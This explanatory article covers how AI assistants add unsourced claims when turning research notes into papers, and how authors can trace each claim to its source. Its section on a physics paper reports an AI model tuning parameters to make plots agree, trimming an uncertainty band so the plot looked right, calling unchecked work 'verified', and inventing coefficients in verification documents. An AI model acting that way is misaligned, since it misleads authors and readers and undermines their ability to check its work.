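# Unsourced claims in AI-drafted scientific text, and how authors trace each claim to its source

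## What an assistant adds when it turns notes into prose

Many researchers now draft papers with an AI assistant, a language model used either on its own or as an agent with access to the author's files. The author supplies notes, such as bullet points, task summaries or a log of results, and the assistant turns them into finished paragraphs, often adding claims that were not in the notes. Some of these additions can be calculated from the notes, some are good guesses and some are wrong, but they all read equally well. The author is responsible for every statement in the paper, and so has to find out which ones are based on the work and which ones the assistant added.

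An invented example shows the problem at its smallest. A researcher has tested a drug on mice in a maze and gives an assistant these notes:

> 24 mice, 12 per group. 2 drug mice excluded. Latency control 41.5 s, drug 34.0 s, p = 0.03. Errors: see file.

Latency is the time a mouse takes to reach the goal. The assistant might return the following paragraph, in which italics mark whatever the notes do not contain in so many words:

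> We *randomly assigned* 24 mice to a control group or a drug group, with 12 mice in each. We excluded two mice from the drug group *because they did not explore the maze*. An observer *blinded to treatment* recorded each animal's latency to reach the goal, *a standard measure of spatial memory in rodents*. Drug-treated mice were faster than controls (34.0 s versus 41.5 s; *Student's t-test, 22 degrees of freedom*, p = 0.03). The *10 remaining* drug mice made *3.42 errors* on average. These results show that *the drug improves spatial memory*.

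About twenty words have become about ninety. The statements in the draft sort as follows.

| In the draft | In the notes | Sort |
|---|---|---|
| 24 mice, 12 per group, two exclusions, both latencies, p = 0.03 | The same | Restated |
| 10 remaining drug mice | 12 per group, 2 excluded | Computed |
| 22 degrees of freedom | 24 mice | Computed, perhaps from the wrong count |
| Randomly assigned | Two equal groups | Inferred |
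| A maze | Latency and errors | Inferred |
| Student's t-test | Two groups and a p value | Inferred |
| The drug improves spatial memory | A shorter latency | Inferred |
| Latency is a standard measure of spatial memory | Nothing | General knowledge |
| The two mice did not explore | Exclusions with no reason | Invented |
| Blinded observer | Nothing | Invented |
| 3.42 errors | A pointer to a file | Undecidable without the file |

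These labels describe how each statement relates to the notes, not what happened inside the model, which the author cannot observe. Some are debatable. One could file "blinded" under general knowledge because methods sections often mention blinding, but that is not evidence that this laboratory used it.

The draft reports 22 degrees of freedom, which doesn't match the 22 mice left after the exclusions. Student's t-test on two independent groups has two fewer degrees of freedom than there are animals, so 22 mice would give 20, and all 24 would give 22. Either the draft's figure is wrong or the test included the two excluded mice. The notes don't contain enough information to tell which.

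The 3.42 has a different defect. If each mouse contributed a whole number of errors, ten mice cannot average 3.42, because a whole number divided by ten has at most one decimal place. The assistant must have made the figure up unless it had the file, in which case it may have copied a value that belongs to other animals. That would be a misattributed number, a real value from the author's files reported for the wrong experiment, metric, group or run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) puts misattributed numbers at roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers in a sample of papers by AI research agents.

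### Unsupported and false

A claim is the smallest statement in a draft that a reader can check by itself. The first sentence of the mouse paragraph makes three claims: there were 24 mice, each group had 12, and the mice were assigned to groups at random. The notes support the two numbers but not the randomisation, so an author who approves the whole sentence because the numbers match accepts "randomly" without a source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that anyone who evaluates free text must state which claims are being judged, and must not turn "X is likely true" into "X is true" when extracting them.

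Primary material is what a claim finally rests on: data, code, run logs, lab records, derivations, or the cited paper itself. Notes do not qualify because they are the author's copy, possibly made in a hurry. A claim is traceable when a specific place in the primary material supports exactly what the claim states. The 41.5 s in the draft matches the notes, but it becomes traceable only when someone finds it in the data. "Randomly assigned" is missing from the notes, but it would become traceable if the lab book contained the randomisation list.

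An unsourced extrapolation is a claim that the assistant added and that neither the notes nor the primary material supports, whether or not it is true. For example, the assistant may write that the observer was blinded when nobody recorded this. The observer may really have been blinded, but the reader has only the author's word for it. The definition doesn't depend on truth because an assistant that writes "blinded" into every animal study will often be right without having any evidence from the particular study.

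A failed search does not prove that a claim lacks a source, so an author who deletes every unmatched claim could remove many sound ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that matches numbers in a paper to the result files behind it. It certified about a quarter of the numbers it examined. Human annotators judged most of the uncertified numbers traceable, 57% in one sample and 72% in another.

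### Contradicting a source and adding to it

Researchers studying automatic summarisation found these problems before anyone drafted papers this way. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) divided unsupported text, which the field calls hallucination, into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, while extrinsic hallucination adds material that a reader cannot infer from it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives an example of each, based on an article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the regulator rejected the vaccine is intrinsic, because it contradicts the article, while one stating that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is extrinsic, because it adds a claim that a reader cannot show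 to be wrong from the article alone.

In the mouse draft, the 22 degrees of freedom conflict with the exclusions, at least on the natural reading that the excluded animals were left out of the analysis. An attentive reader can catch that by comparing the draft with the notes. Comparison works poorly on additions such as "blinded", which conflicts with nothing because the notes have no entry about the observer.

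Some additions are accurate and useful. Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare BBC articles with the one-sentence introductions the journalists had written, and about three quarters of the introductions contained something the article did not support. The journalists knew the story, and one correctly dated a mayoral election to 2016 though the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues therefore defend additions that are true and improve the summary. That defence applies poorly to a methods section, because the reason two particular mice left an unpublished experiment cannot have been in a language model's training text, as the date of a London election may well have been.

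In *FaithBench*, a collection of hard cases from machine-written summaries, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) call an addition benign when world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. The remark that latency is a standard measure of spatial memory may qualify, and a citation could support it, but world knowledge cannot support the word "blinded". Bao and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness to a source from truth. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. Their annotators, most of them specialists, agreed fairly well on clear cases and much less when borderline ones were included. Two careful co-authors may therefore disagree about the same added phrase.

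The same word can be a hallucination under one definition and not under another. Suppose an assistant writes "blinded" when the author's records don't mention blinding. Maynez and colleagues would call this an extrinsic hallucination. Liu and colleagues classify claims as true, false or unknown against a stated reference and call only the false ones hallucinations, so they would classify "blinded" as unknown.

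In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the situation of an author with notes. They gave coding agents a short overview of a published paper, along with its tables, figures, references and, where available, code. The agents wrote the full paper from these materials, and the researchers compared the result with the original. They classified claims as supported, neutral or contradictory, noting that a claim's absence from the original does not imply contradiction. "Blinded" would be neutral. The headline counts exclude neutral claims and ranged from about three to more than ten per paper, depending on the agent.

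Their comparison also uses the finished paper, which contains more than the overview did. If an agent guessed "randomly assigned" and the original paper contained that detail, the guess would count as supported. This is a reasonable way to grade writing systems, but an author also needs to know about lucky guesses. A draft with a low error count in such a study may still contain many unsourced details.

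### A test for whether a source supports a statement

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test for attribution that needs no theory of truth. A statement *s* is attributable to an identified source *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*."

In the test Rashkin and colleagues use to check a statement against its source, the reader first expands the statement so that it can be understood on its own. In one of their examples, a system answers a question about George Harrison with "he was 25 years old", which the reader expands to say that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source doesn't give his age, but it says he was born in February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968. The statement passes because the reader may do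 arithmetic on what the source contains, but may not add assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly and to fail any text that changed a small detail, misled by its wording or left out important context.

The test quickly sorts most claims in the mouse draft. "According to the notes, ten drug mice remained" passes because the number can be worked out from the notes by subtraction. "According to the notes, an observer blinded to treatment recorded the latency" fails, which is easier to notice with the added phrase than in the original sentence. "According to the notes, the drug improves spatial memory" also fails, but this is slower to spot. A shorter latency does suggest better memory, but a mouse that runs faster would also have a shorter latency.

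The test also applies to tables. Rashkin and colleagues show a model's description of a baseball player's career statistics in which his 1,780 games are listed as hits and his 1,562 hits as stolen bases. "According to the table, he had 1,562 stolen bases" is false, but someone searching only for the digits would have missed the error because both numbers are in the table.

Rashkin and colleagues call this kind of check necessary but not sufficient, because it establishes only that a source supports a statement, and the source may be wrong. If the researcher typed 41.5 where the data had 45.1, a draft that repeats 41.5 will match the notes but not the data, which is why *P* should be the primary material wherever that exists. Strictness also varies with the judge. When two of the team members rated a small set of answers and summaries themselves, they tended to be harsher than the trained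 annotators wherever the wording was vague. One statement named John Mayer as the founder of a charity, but the source's sentence about its founding gave only the surname. The annotators accepted the source as support, but the team members did not. People tend to fill gaps from their own knowledge when they can, often without noticing.

### Summarising and extending

Most of this research studied summaries, which are shorter than their sources. Prose written from notes is usually longer than its source, so the typical errors differ. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) provides an error list for judging summaries of financial texts, with separate entries for omitted qualifiers, over-generalisation, fabricated detail and unsupported inference. One would expect the first two when text has to shrink, because phrases such as "in this strain" or "on the first day" are easy to drop. Fabricated detail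 and unsupported inference are more likely when an assistant expands notes. A methods paragraph usually reports the allocation, blinding, exclusions and test, but twenty words of notes cover few of these, so the assistant may invent the rest.

The author can find lost qualifications by going through the source and checking that each condition appears in the draft. To find added details, the author checks each claim in the draft against the source. Doing only one of these checks will miss many of the errors the other would catch.

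A single sentence can both omit details from the notes and add a claim that isn't in them. "The drug improves spatial memory" leaves out the species, the number of animals and the fact that the evidence is one measure in one experiment. It also turns a time recorded in the notes into a claim about a mental capacity. Miyai and colleagues count overly strong generalisations as minor errors and wrong numbers as major ones. That may be fair for a benchmark, but in a paper, the broad sentence is the one other people will repeat.

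### Why notes carry more risk than full text

People leave what they already know out of their notes. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, describe the same habit in conversation, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that cooperative speakers say enough and no more. In one of their dialogues, Greg and Betsy argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", which is plausible, but neither speaker had said so. Ferracane and colleagues call this pattern circumstantial inference, meaning a conclusion drawn from hints without direct evidence. It made up about 38% of the errors they found in summaries by the two language models they tested, against 1% for an older system, so a larger share of the more fluent models' errors were of a kind that is harder to see.

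Ferracane and colleagues accept that such guesses can be reasonable in small talk, but add that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk of blood sugar is more serious than inferring a family tie. Guesses about laboratory notes are closer to the medical case. Researchers also write these notes for themselves, so they can leave out more than they could in a conversation.

The author then reads the draft while remembering details the notes left out. "Randomly assigned" feels familiar because the author remembers either randomising the mice or that the laboratory usually does, and the two memories are hard to tell apart. Rashkin and colleagues found that annotators who could see the source were too forgiving when judging whether a text was clear by itself, so they hid the source during that step. An author checking a draft can't similarly set aside their memory of the experiment. When an assistant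 edits a full paragraph, the author can at least compare the new sentence with the earlier one, but there is no earlier sentence to compare with "blinded".

People can also misremember who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up solutions to everyday problems in one to three keywords, then expand each solution into a sentence, using a chatbot for some steps and not for others. A week later the researchers showed them the sentences and asked where the idea and the wording had come from. When people had done both steps alone, they identified each source correctly about 92% of the time. When the idea was theirs and the chatbot had helped to write it out, they were right 64% of the time about the idea and 80% about the wording. In that condition, their confidence about the idea's source averaged 80 out of 100 and was barely higher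 when they were right than when they were wrong.

The result is indirectly relevant because expanding keywords into a sentence is a small version of turning notes into prose. But the participants wrote about plastic waste and bus apps, with no data behind them, and nobody asked them about single details such as "blinded". A researcher may remember a real experiment better. Manuscripts take months, though, and the participants were this confused about three keywords and a sentence after only a week.

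## Preparing the notes, and what thin notes cost

An author who writes down the details of an experiment before drafting can check the draft against those notes, which are more reliable than memory. Fuller notes also leave the assistant less to add. When researchers had one model write papers from both short and long overviews, it made about a quarter as many serious errors with the long ones.

### Why an assistant fills a gap

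Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, so it learns which words usually follow others. Papers on animal experiments often state that the researchers assigned the animals at random and blinded the observer. An assistant writing up the maze experiment is likely to report both steps, whether or not the researchers took them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this training leads to false statements even if everything in the training text is true. Models rarely make mistakes in spelling and grammar, which follow patterns that recur throughout the text, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model can reproduce a famous person's birthday because the date appears many times in its training text, but for an obscure person it may have learned only what dates look like. Their 2026 paper,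 *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extends the argument with a new experiment.

Their proof compares producing a statement with judging one. Suppose someone mixes valid statements and random errors half and half, then uses the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model would produce it with a probability above a set threshold. The following then holds:

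> *e* ≥ 2*m* − *r* − *δ*

Here *e* is the proportion of the model's own output that is wrong, and *m* is the proportion of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. *r* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. It is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and ordinary training keeps it small. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model may sort little better than chance. Then *m* is close to one half, and nearly everything the model produces on the subject is wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show, in a simplified setting, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

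An unpublished experiment is a more extreme case than an obscure birthday. The sentence "We excluded two mice because they" has a common form, so the assistant can complete it fluently with no basis for the ending. The proof doesn't give an error rate for this situation, because it covers models before any further training and because Kalai and colleagues set aside errors that nobody could judge from the prompt and the reply alone. A false claim that an experiment was "blinded" is such an error, since checking it requires knowing what happened in the laboratory.

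Further training does make language models invent less, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's o4-mini gave wrong answers to more than three quarters of 4,326 short factual questions. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

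Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four leading models, using the same questions. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would have left the remedy out. When the question stated how the answer would be scored, the remedy improved every model's score. Without it, the models still guessed too much even when told that each error would lose them three points. All four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

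These are trivia questions, and nobody grades a methods section that way. But developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar pressure in that training. People often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can be rewarded more than an admission of ignorance. A rater comparing two methods paragraphs, one with "blinded" and one with a blank, can't check the lab book and may well choose the one that looks complete.

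If incentives are part of the cause, changing them should change the behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, but this doesn't mean that an assistant must fail at copying twenty words of notes.

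### When the material covers only part of the question

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) comes closer to the situation of an author with notes. It reports a small test in which models received reference material that answered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an even smaller model, did so on 90%. Both also added something unsupported to about a quarter of the parts the material did cover.

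Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut the rate on uncovered parts to zero for Haiku and 6% for Llama. So both models could stay within the material, but by default they added to it. Neither is among the strongest current models, and answering a short question is easier than writing a paper, where an assistant has many more gaps to fill and often a page length to reach.

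The format of a request also affects whether a model invents missing information. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions that the input could not answer, such as a question about the replies to a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies. When asked about the replies in ordinary prose, GPT-5.5 gave answers that noted the missing information 98% of the time. When the models had to fill in a form, ten of the thirteen invented an answer every time. Adding "insufficient evidence" as a permitted entry helped only the leading commercial models. The nine open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did not use it.

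A journal's methods template with headings for randomisation, blinding and exclusions resembles such a form but is less strict, because an assistant can write "not recorded" under a heading, whereas a form may accept only certain values. Still, an author who supplies twenty words of notes and a full set of headings is asking for more text than the notes can support.

### Rewriting 51 papers from short overviews

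Miyai and colleagues measured the result for 51 whole papers from leading AI conferences of 2025 and 2026. GPT-5 condensed each paper into an overview averaging 463 words, and the researchers checked by hand that the overviews contained enough information to reconstruct the papers. The agents also received the tables, figures, references, any released code, and a template with the original section headings.

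The writing prompt required a complete and accurate paper of a set number of pages, and a later prompt required the agent to adjust the text to that length. Neither included instructions for handling a missing detail. Adding the single sentence that worked so well in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* might have lowered the error counts here.

To find errors, GPT-5.4 extracted the claims from each section and compared them with the original paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then used the original's source files and code to recheck every claim GPT-5.4 flagged as contradictory. The error columns below give the average number of major contradictions per paper, such as wrong numbers, invented results and incorrect descriptions of the method. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

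| Agent and model | Presentation, 1 to 5 | Errors in methods | Errors in experiments | Errors in whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.26 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Claude Code, team of agents, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.82 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 9.8 |

The methods and experiments sections account for 71% to 84% of each agent's errors. These sections are usually long, so they may have more errors partly because they contain more claims. They also hold most of the details specific to one study. Abstracts and introductions, which mostly restate the overview, averaged fewer than one error each.

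Claude Code's rewrite of the paper on PINO, a system that animates groups of interacting people, contained 13 major contradictions of the original. It gave a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.003, and 50 optimisation steps instead of 100. It also described a penalty on abrupt changes of velocity, where the original penalises acceleration. Both wrong numbers are ordinary values for work of this kind, so a reader would have no reason to question them.

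Miyai and colleagues describe a trade-off between presentation and accuracy. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the best presentation score but made more than three times as many errors as Codex with GPT-5.4. The presentation score mostly measures coverage. A missing element gets 1 out of 5, while one with slightly imprecise details can get 4, so the score favours an agent that writes something over one that leaves a gap. The trade-off doesn't always hold, since Codex with GPT-5.4 beat Claude Code with Sonnet 4 on both measures.

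### What the error count leaves out

The count includes only serious contradictions of the original paper, so it leaves out claims that the original neither supports nor contradicts. For example, Claude Code's version of the PINO paper states that generating a short two-person sequence takes about 90 seconds on a named graphics processor. None of the 13 contradictions concerns that figure, so the original may support it or may not mention running time at all. If nobody measured the running time, the figure is an unsourced extrapolation that the count misses. The counts in the table therefore understate how much the agents added without a source.

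Miyai and colleagues also checked 97 of the flagged claims by hand and found that 96% were real contradictions or fabrications. This suggests that few of the counted errors are false alarms, but it doesn't show how many errors the software missed. They did not try to measure that because finding every error in a paper takes too much labour. GPT-5.4 was also grading some of its own writing, and a check of flagged claims would not show whether it missed more errors there.

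Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since this test, so the figures describe the agents of early 2026. In the table, upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 cut Codex's errors from 10.2 to 3.0, but upgrading from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 cut Claude Code's only from 12.0 to 10.4. Usman's results with the later GPT-5.5 suggest that a strong model may flag a gap in one setting and fill it in another.

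### What longer overviews changed

For 12 of the papers, Miyai and colleagues also prepared a long overview, averaging 1,492 words, and had the two Claude models write from each version.

| Model | Errors, short overview | Errors, long overview | Presentation, short | Presentation, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 3.49 | 3.64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 3.83 | 4.17 |

The newer model made slightly more errors than the older one on these papers when given short overviews, but fewer than half as many when given long ones. Presentation also improved, so an author who writes fuller notes doesn't have to give up readability for accuracy.

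The extra thousand words were mostly technical. GPT-5 was prompted to keep each section of the short overviews to a few sentences, and to include formulas, specific numbers and method details in the long ones. Miyai and colleagues print both versions for EgoLife, a paper on a week of recordings from camera glasses. According to the short version, the system retrieves the best-matching evidence before it answers a question. The long version also includes the settings, which are to retrieve three 30-second clips and rank them by their text descriptions alone. An agent with only the short version would have to find these settings in the code, leave them out or make them up.

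The test used a small sample of twelve papers and didn't separate length from content. Tripling the number of words about the motivation would probably have done little for the methods section. The test also counted only contradictions, so it doesn't show whether harmless-looking additions became rarer too. And because GPT-5 wrote the overviews from finished papers, the long ones contained more of the text that the agents had to reproduce, whereas with real notes the author has to supply those details.

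### PaperOrchestra and its 200 papers

*PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of agents that turns an idea summary and an experimental log into a finished paper. It tests them on a larger benchmark, with materials derived from 200 conference papers. A language model used each paper to write the log, a sparse summary of about 590 words, and a dense one of about 1,070 words that kept the equations.

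Song and colleagues measured how well the citations matched those in the original and how AI reviewers rated the result. They also had language models choose between papers by different systems, and ran a smaller test with 11 researchers. Two language models compared papers written from the dense and sparse summaries. They chose the dense version in 43% to 56% of cases and the sparse one in 18% to 24%, and the rest were ties. Detailed notes appear to produce better papers by this standard too.

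None of these measures counts the claims in a paper that are missing from the log. The models that compared whole papers judged qualities such as scientific depth, logical flow and clarity, and an invented detail can improve all of them. Miyai and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers with worse fabrications. PaperOrchestra also revises each draft in response to a simulated reviewer and keeps a revision if the overall score rises, but a higher score doesn't show whether a new detail came from the log. Song and colleagues leave it to users to verify the output.

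### What to write down

The benchmarks used notes that a language model had distilled from polished papers. People's own notes leave out more. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an audit that compared 98 consultation notes written by clinicians with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger of the two collections, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. Some notes also stated a tentative judgement as fact, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Clinical notes are meant to leave things out, so not every omission is a mistake. But the audit is a good reason to write notes with the data files and lab book open, and to keep words such as "probably" where a finding is uncertain.

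Most of the effort should go into methods and results, where the agents made most of their errors. For an experiment like the one with the mice, the notes should give:

- the number of subjects in each group, at the start and after exclusions
- every exclusion, with its reason and who decided on it
- what each measure is, its unit, and whether a value is a mean, a median or a total
- the exact test, and which subjects went into it
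- the path to the file behind each number, with the column or line
- anything a reader would expect that the team did not do, marked "not done"
- anything the author cannot establish, marked "not known"

Suppose the author of the mouse notes goes back to the records with this list. The new notes might read:

> - Animals: 24 mice, 12 control and 12 drug (12 and 10 after exclusions).
> - Exclusions: 2 drug mice, because the maze door jammed during their trials (lab book, p. 41). The experimenter made the decision that day.
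> - Allocation to groups: not known; no randomisation list found so far.
> - Blinding: not done. The person timing the mice knew the groups.
> - Latency: seconds from release to goal, averaged over 3 trials per mouse, all on one day. Group means were 41.5 for control and 34.0 for drug (data/latency.csv, column mean_s).
> - Test: Welch's t-test, two-sided, p = 0.03 (analysis/latency.R); not known whether the script drops the 2 excluded mice.
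> - Errors: wrong turns per mouse over the 3 trials, in whole numbers (data/errors.csv); group means not calculated.
> - Running speed: not measured.
> - Other memory tests: not done.

Several guesses in the assistant's first draft were wrong. The mice left the experiment because a door jammed, not because they failed to explore. The test was Welch's t-test, not Student's, which assumes that the two groups have equal variance. The software R runs Welch's version by default, so an author who had written only "t-test" might not have noticed the difference.

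The entry on blinding also makes a later error easier to catch. If the assistant writes "blinded" again, anyone who compares the draft with the notes can see the contradiction. The entry on running speed similarly helps with the claim about memory, because both the assistant and the author can see from it that nobody ruled out faster running.

"Not done" and "not known" call for different action. The author can simply report the lack of blinding in the paper. For the allocation, the author may need to ask whoever handled the cages, and if nobody knows, the paper should state that the team has no record of how it assigned the mice. If the author leaves both entries blank, the assistant can't tell them apart and will probably write "randomly assigned" and "blinded".

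File paths help only if the assistant can open the files. An agent working in the project folder can read data/errors.csv and calculate the means. A chatbot without access has only the file name, much as it had only "Errors: see file" in the first version of the notes. In that case the author should calculate the two means and add them to the notes, or paste in the 22 values with each mouse's group.

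## Drafting with the assistant so that gaps stay visible

Fuller notes leave fewer gaps, but an assistant can still fill the remaining ones without telling the author, and it can alter correct material as it writes. *Vibe physics* (2026), by Harvard physics professor Matthew Schwartz, describes in detail how this happens over a whole paper. Schwartz supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 during the last two weeks of December 2025, and Anthropic published his account on its website.

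### A physics paper written through prompts

The paper is about the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations break down at a kink in its distribution known as the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He chose this problem partly because he was confident he could solve it himself. He first asked all the leading models for the complete paper in a single prompt, and they all failed. He then worked with Claude step by step, using only typed instructions. He edited no files and pasted in none of his own calculations, though he allowed himself to pass on work by OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

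The three models each proposed a plan and merged the best ideas, and Claude broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. It wrote up each task in its own file and summarised each stage in another. Before starting a new task, it read its previous summary, so it could look up earlier results instead of relying on a long conversation. The numbered plan also made skipped work easy to notice. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after finishing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first, and later tried to merge two tasks into one.

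Schwartz then told Claude to turn the task files into a paper, beginning with the title, abstract, introduction and first section. The first attempt read like notes. The writing improved when he asked for more prose, but Claude kept leaving out results. So before each new section, he had Claude go through the task files one by one and check that the draft included everything. These checks often found formulas in the draft that didn't match Claude's own task files. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references, which looked professional until Schwartz read it closely.

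Comparing a draft with the task files can show that a formula changed between the files and the paper. If the formula was already wrong in the files, which Claude had also written, someone has to check the derivation to find the error.

### How the errors came to light

When Schwartz read the draft, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the underlying mistake. He questioned one term, and Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem".

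Claude did something similar with the uncertainty band, the shaded region around a predicted curve that shows how far off the prediction might be. Schwartz had asked for a band that combined three sources of uncertainty: the initial high-energy collision, the jets of particles that come out of it, and the low-energy radiation around them. Claude dropped the variations from the first source as too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as he had hoped. He doesn't say how he discovered the changes, only that the plot was "too good". By then Claude had stopped finding errors when he asked it to look for them, and he concluded he would have to check every step himself.

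The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, on which the rest of the paper depended. A factorisation formula splits a difficult calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Claude had copied part of the paper's formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He found it while reviewing a revised draft and took hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part was wrong and asked for a new derivation from first principles, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated what followed from it.

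In the mouse draft, the assistant made a small version of the same error by writing "Student's t-test" when the laboratory had used Welch's. In both cases, a familiar version replaced the correct one. Claude did this in code too, simplifying a formula to fit patterns from other examples. It also kept returning to textbook conventions even after Schwartz had made it write down the ones he was using. An author who did something unusual should therefore first check the passage that describes it.

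Some errors appeared in documents meant to catch them. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify that its formulas agreed with an ordinary calculation carried to a fixed number of terms, Claude repeatedly produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. When he objected, Claude conceded that it had invented terms in one document. In the same document, Claude had also argued that the coefficients in an appendix were "constructed to satisfy" a requirement, which doesn't test whether they do.

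Claude would also write "verified" about things it had not checked. To get a real check, Schwartz had to ask whether it had honestly checked everything, or tell it to go line by line. Asking it to redo a calculation revealed more. The draft stated in two places that low-energy radiation raises the C-parameter in proportion to its energy. When Claude redid the calculation, it reported that the draft had simply asserted this and that the relationship was actually quadratic.

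Tests with a definite expected result were especially useful. Schwartz walked Claude through the standard ones in his field, such as checking whether a formula agrees with known results in a simpler limit, and each exposed mistakes in the equations or the code. Claude hadn't known which tests to run, but once Schwartz told it, it ran each in about five minutes. A student who didn't know how might take two weeks.

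He also had Claude write out every calculation in much more detail than the paper needed, and gave these versions to GPT and Gemini. The models caught one another's errors, and he took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard convention for removing infinities from this kind of calculation.

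The paper went through 110 drafts, and Schwartz considers the corrected version a valuable contribution to quantum field theory, with a new factorisation theorem and predictions that experiments can test. He estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI. However, he is judging his own paper on the website of Anthropic, which makes the model. He also describes only one project, with a model that Anthropic has since replaced, so his account can't show how common these errors are. The good outcome depended on his expertise, because an author who couldn't recognise the wrong factorisation formula might have published it. He has since stopped leaving all the writing to Claude, because he enjoys writing papers and writing helps him think.

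A physicist like Schwartz can usually check a doubtful formula by deriving it again, but an author reporting an experiment can't derive whether the person timing the mice knew which group each mouse was in. If the notes don't record this, the assistant has to report the gap.

### What developers want their models to do

Reporting such a gap fits the published descriptions of how Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), dated the month after Schwartz's project, Anthropic wants Claude to assert only what it believes to be true and to acknowledge when it doesn't know something relevant. Claude should also avoid creating false impressions, including through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Presenting a plot as complete after removing part of its uncertainty would violate that standard.

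Anthropic also wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. But a request to write up the maze experiment may be clear even though the assistant lacks a fact about the laboratory. The rule about acknowledging ignorance fits that case better than the rule about asking for clarification.

Claude's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, in which Claude puts something forward as true, but not text that both sides understand isn't a direct expression of its views, such as a persuasive essay. A methods section written as "we" is harder to classify because the author requested it and will sign it, but also expects its details to come from the notes. If Claude writes "blinded" without support in the notes, the author may well believe the notes support it, so the rule against deception seems to apply.

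OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new text similar in substance to the previous one. When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings and ask for clarification as needed.

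A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule closer to what an author needs. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it as a guideline, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, explains that context alone can override a guideline. Overriding a stronger default, such as truthfulness, takes an explicit instruction. A journal template and a required page count might therefore make a model less likely to state its assumptions, even if the author never intended that.

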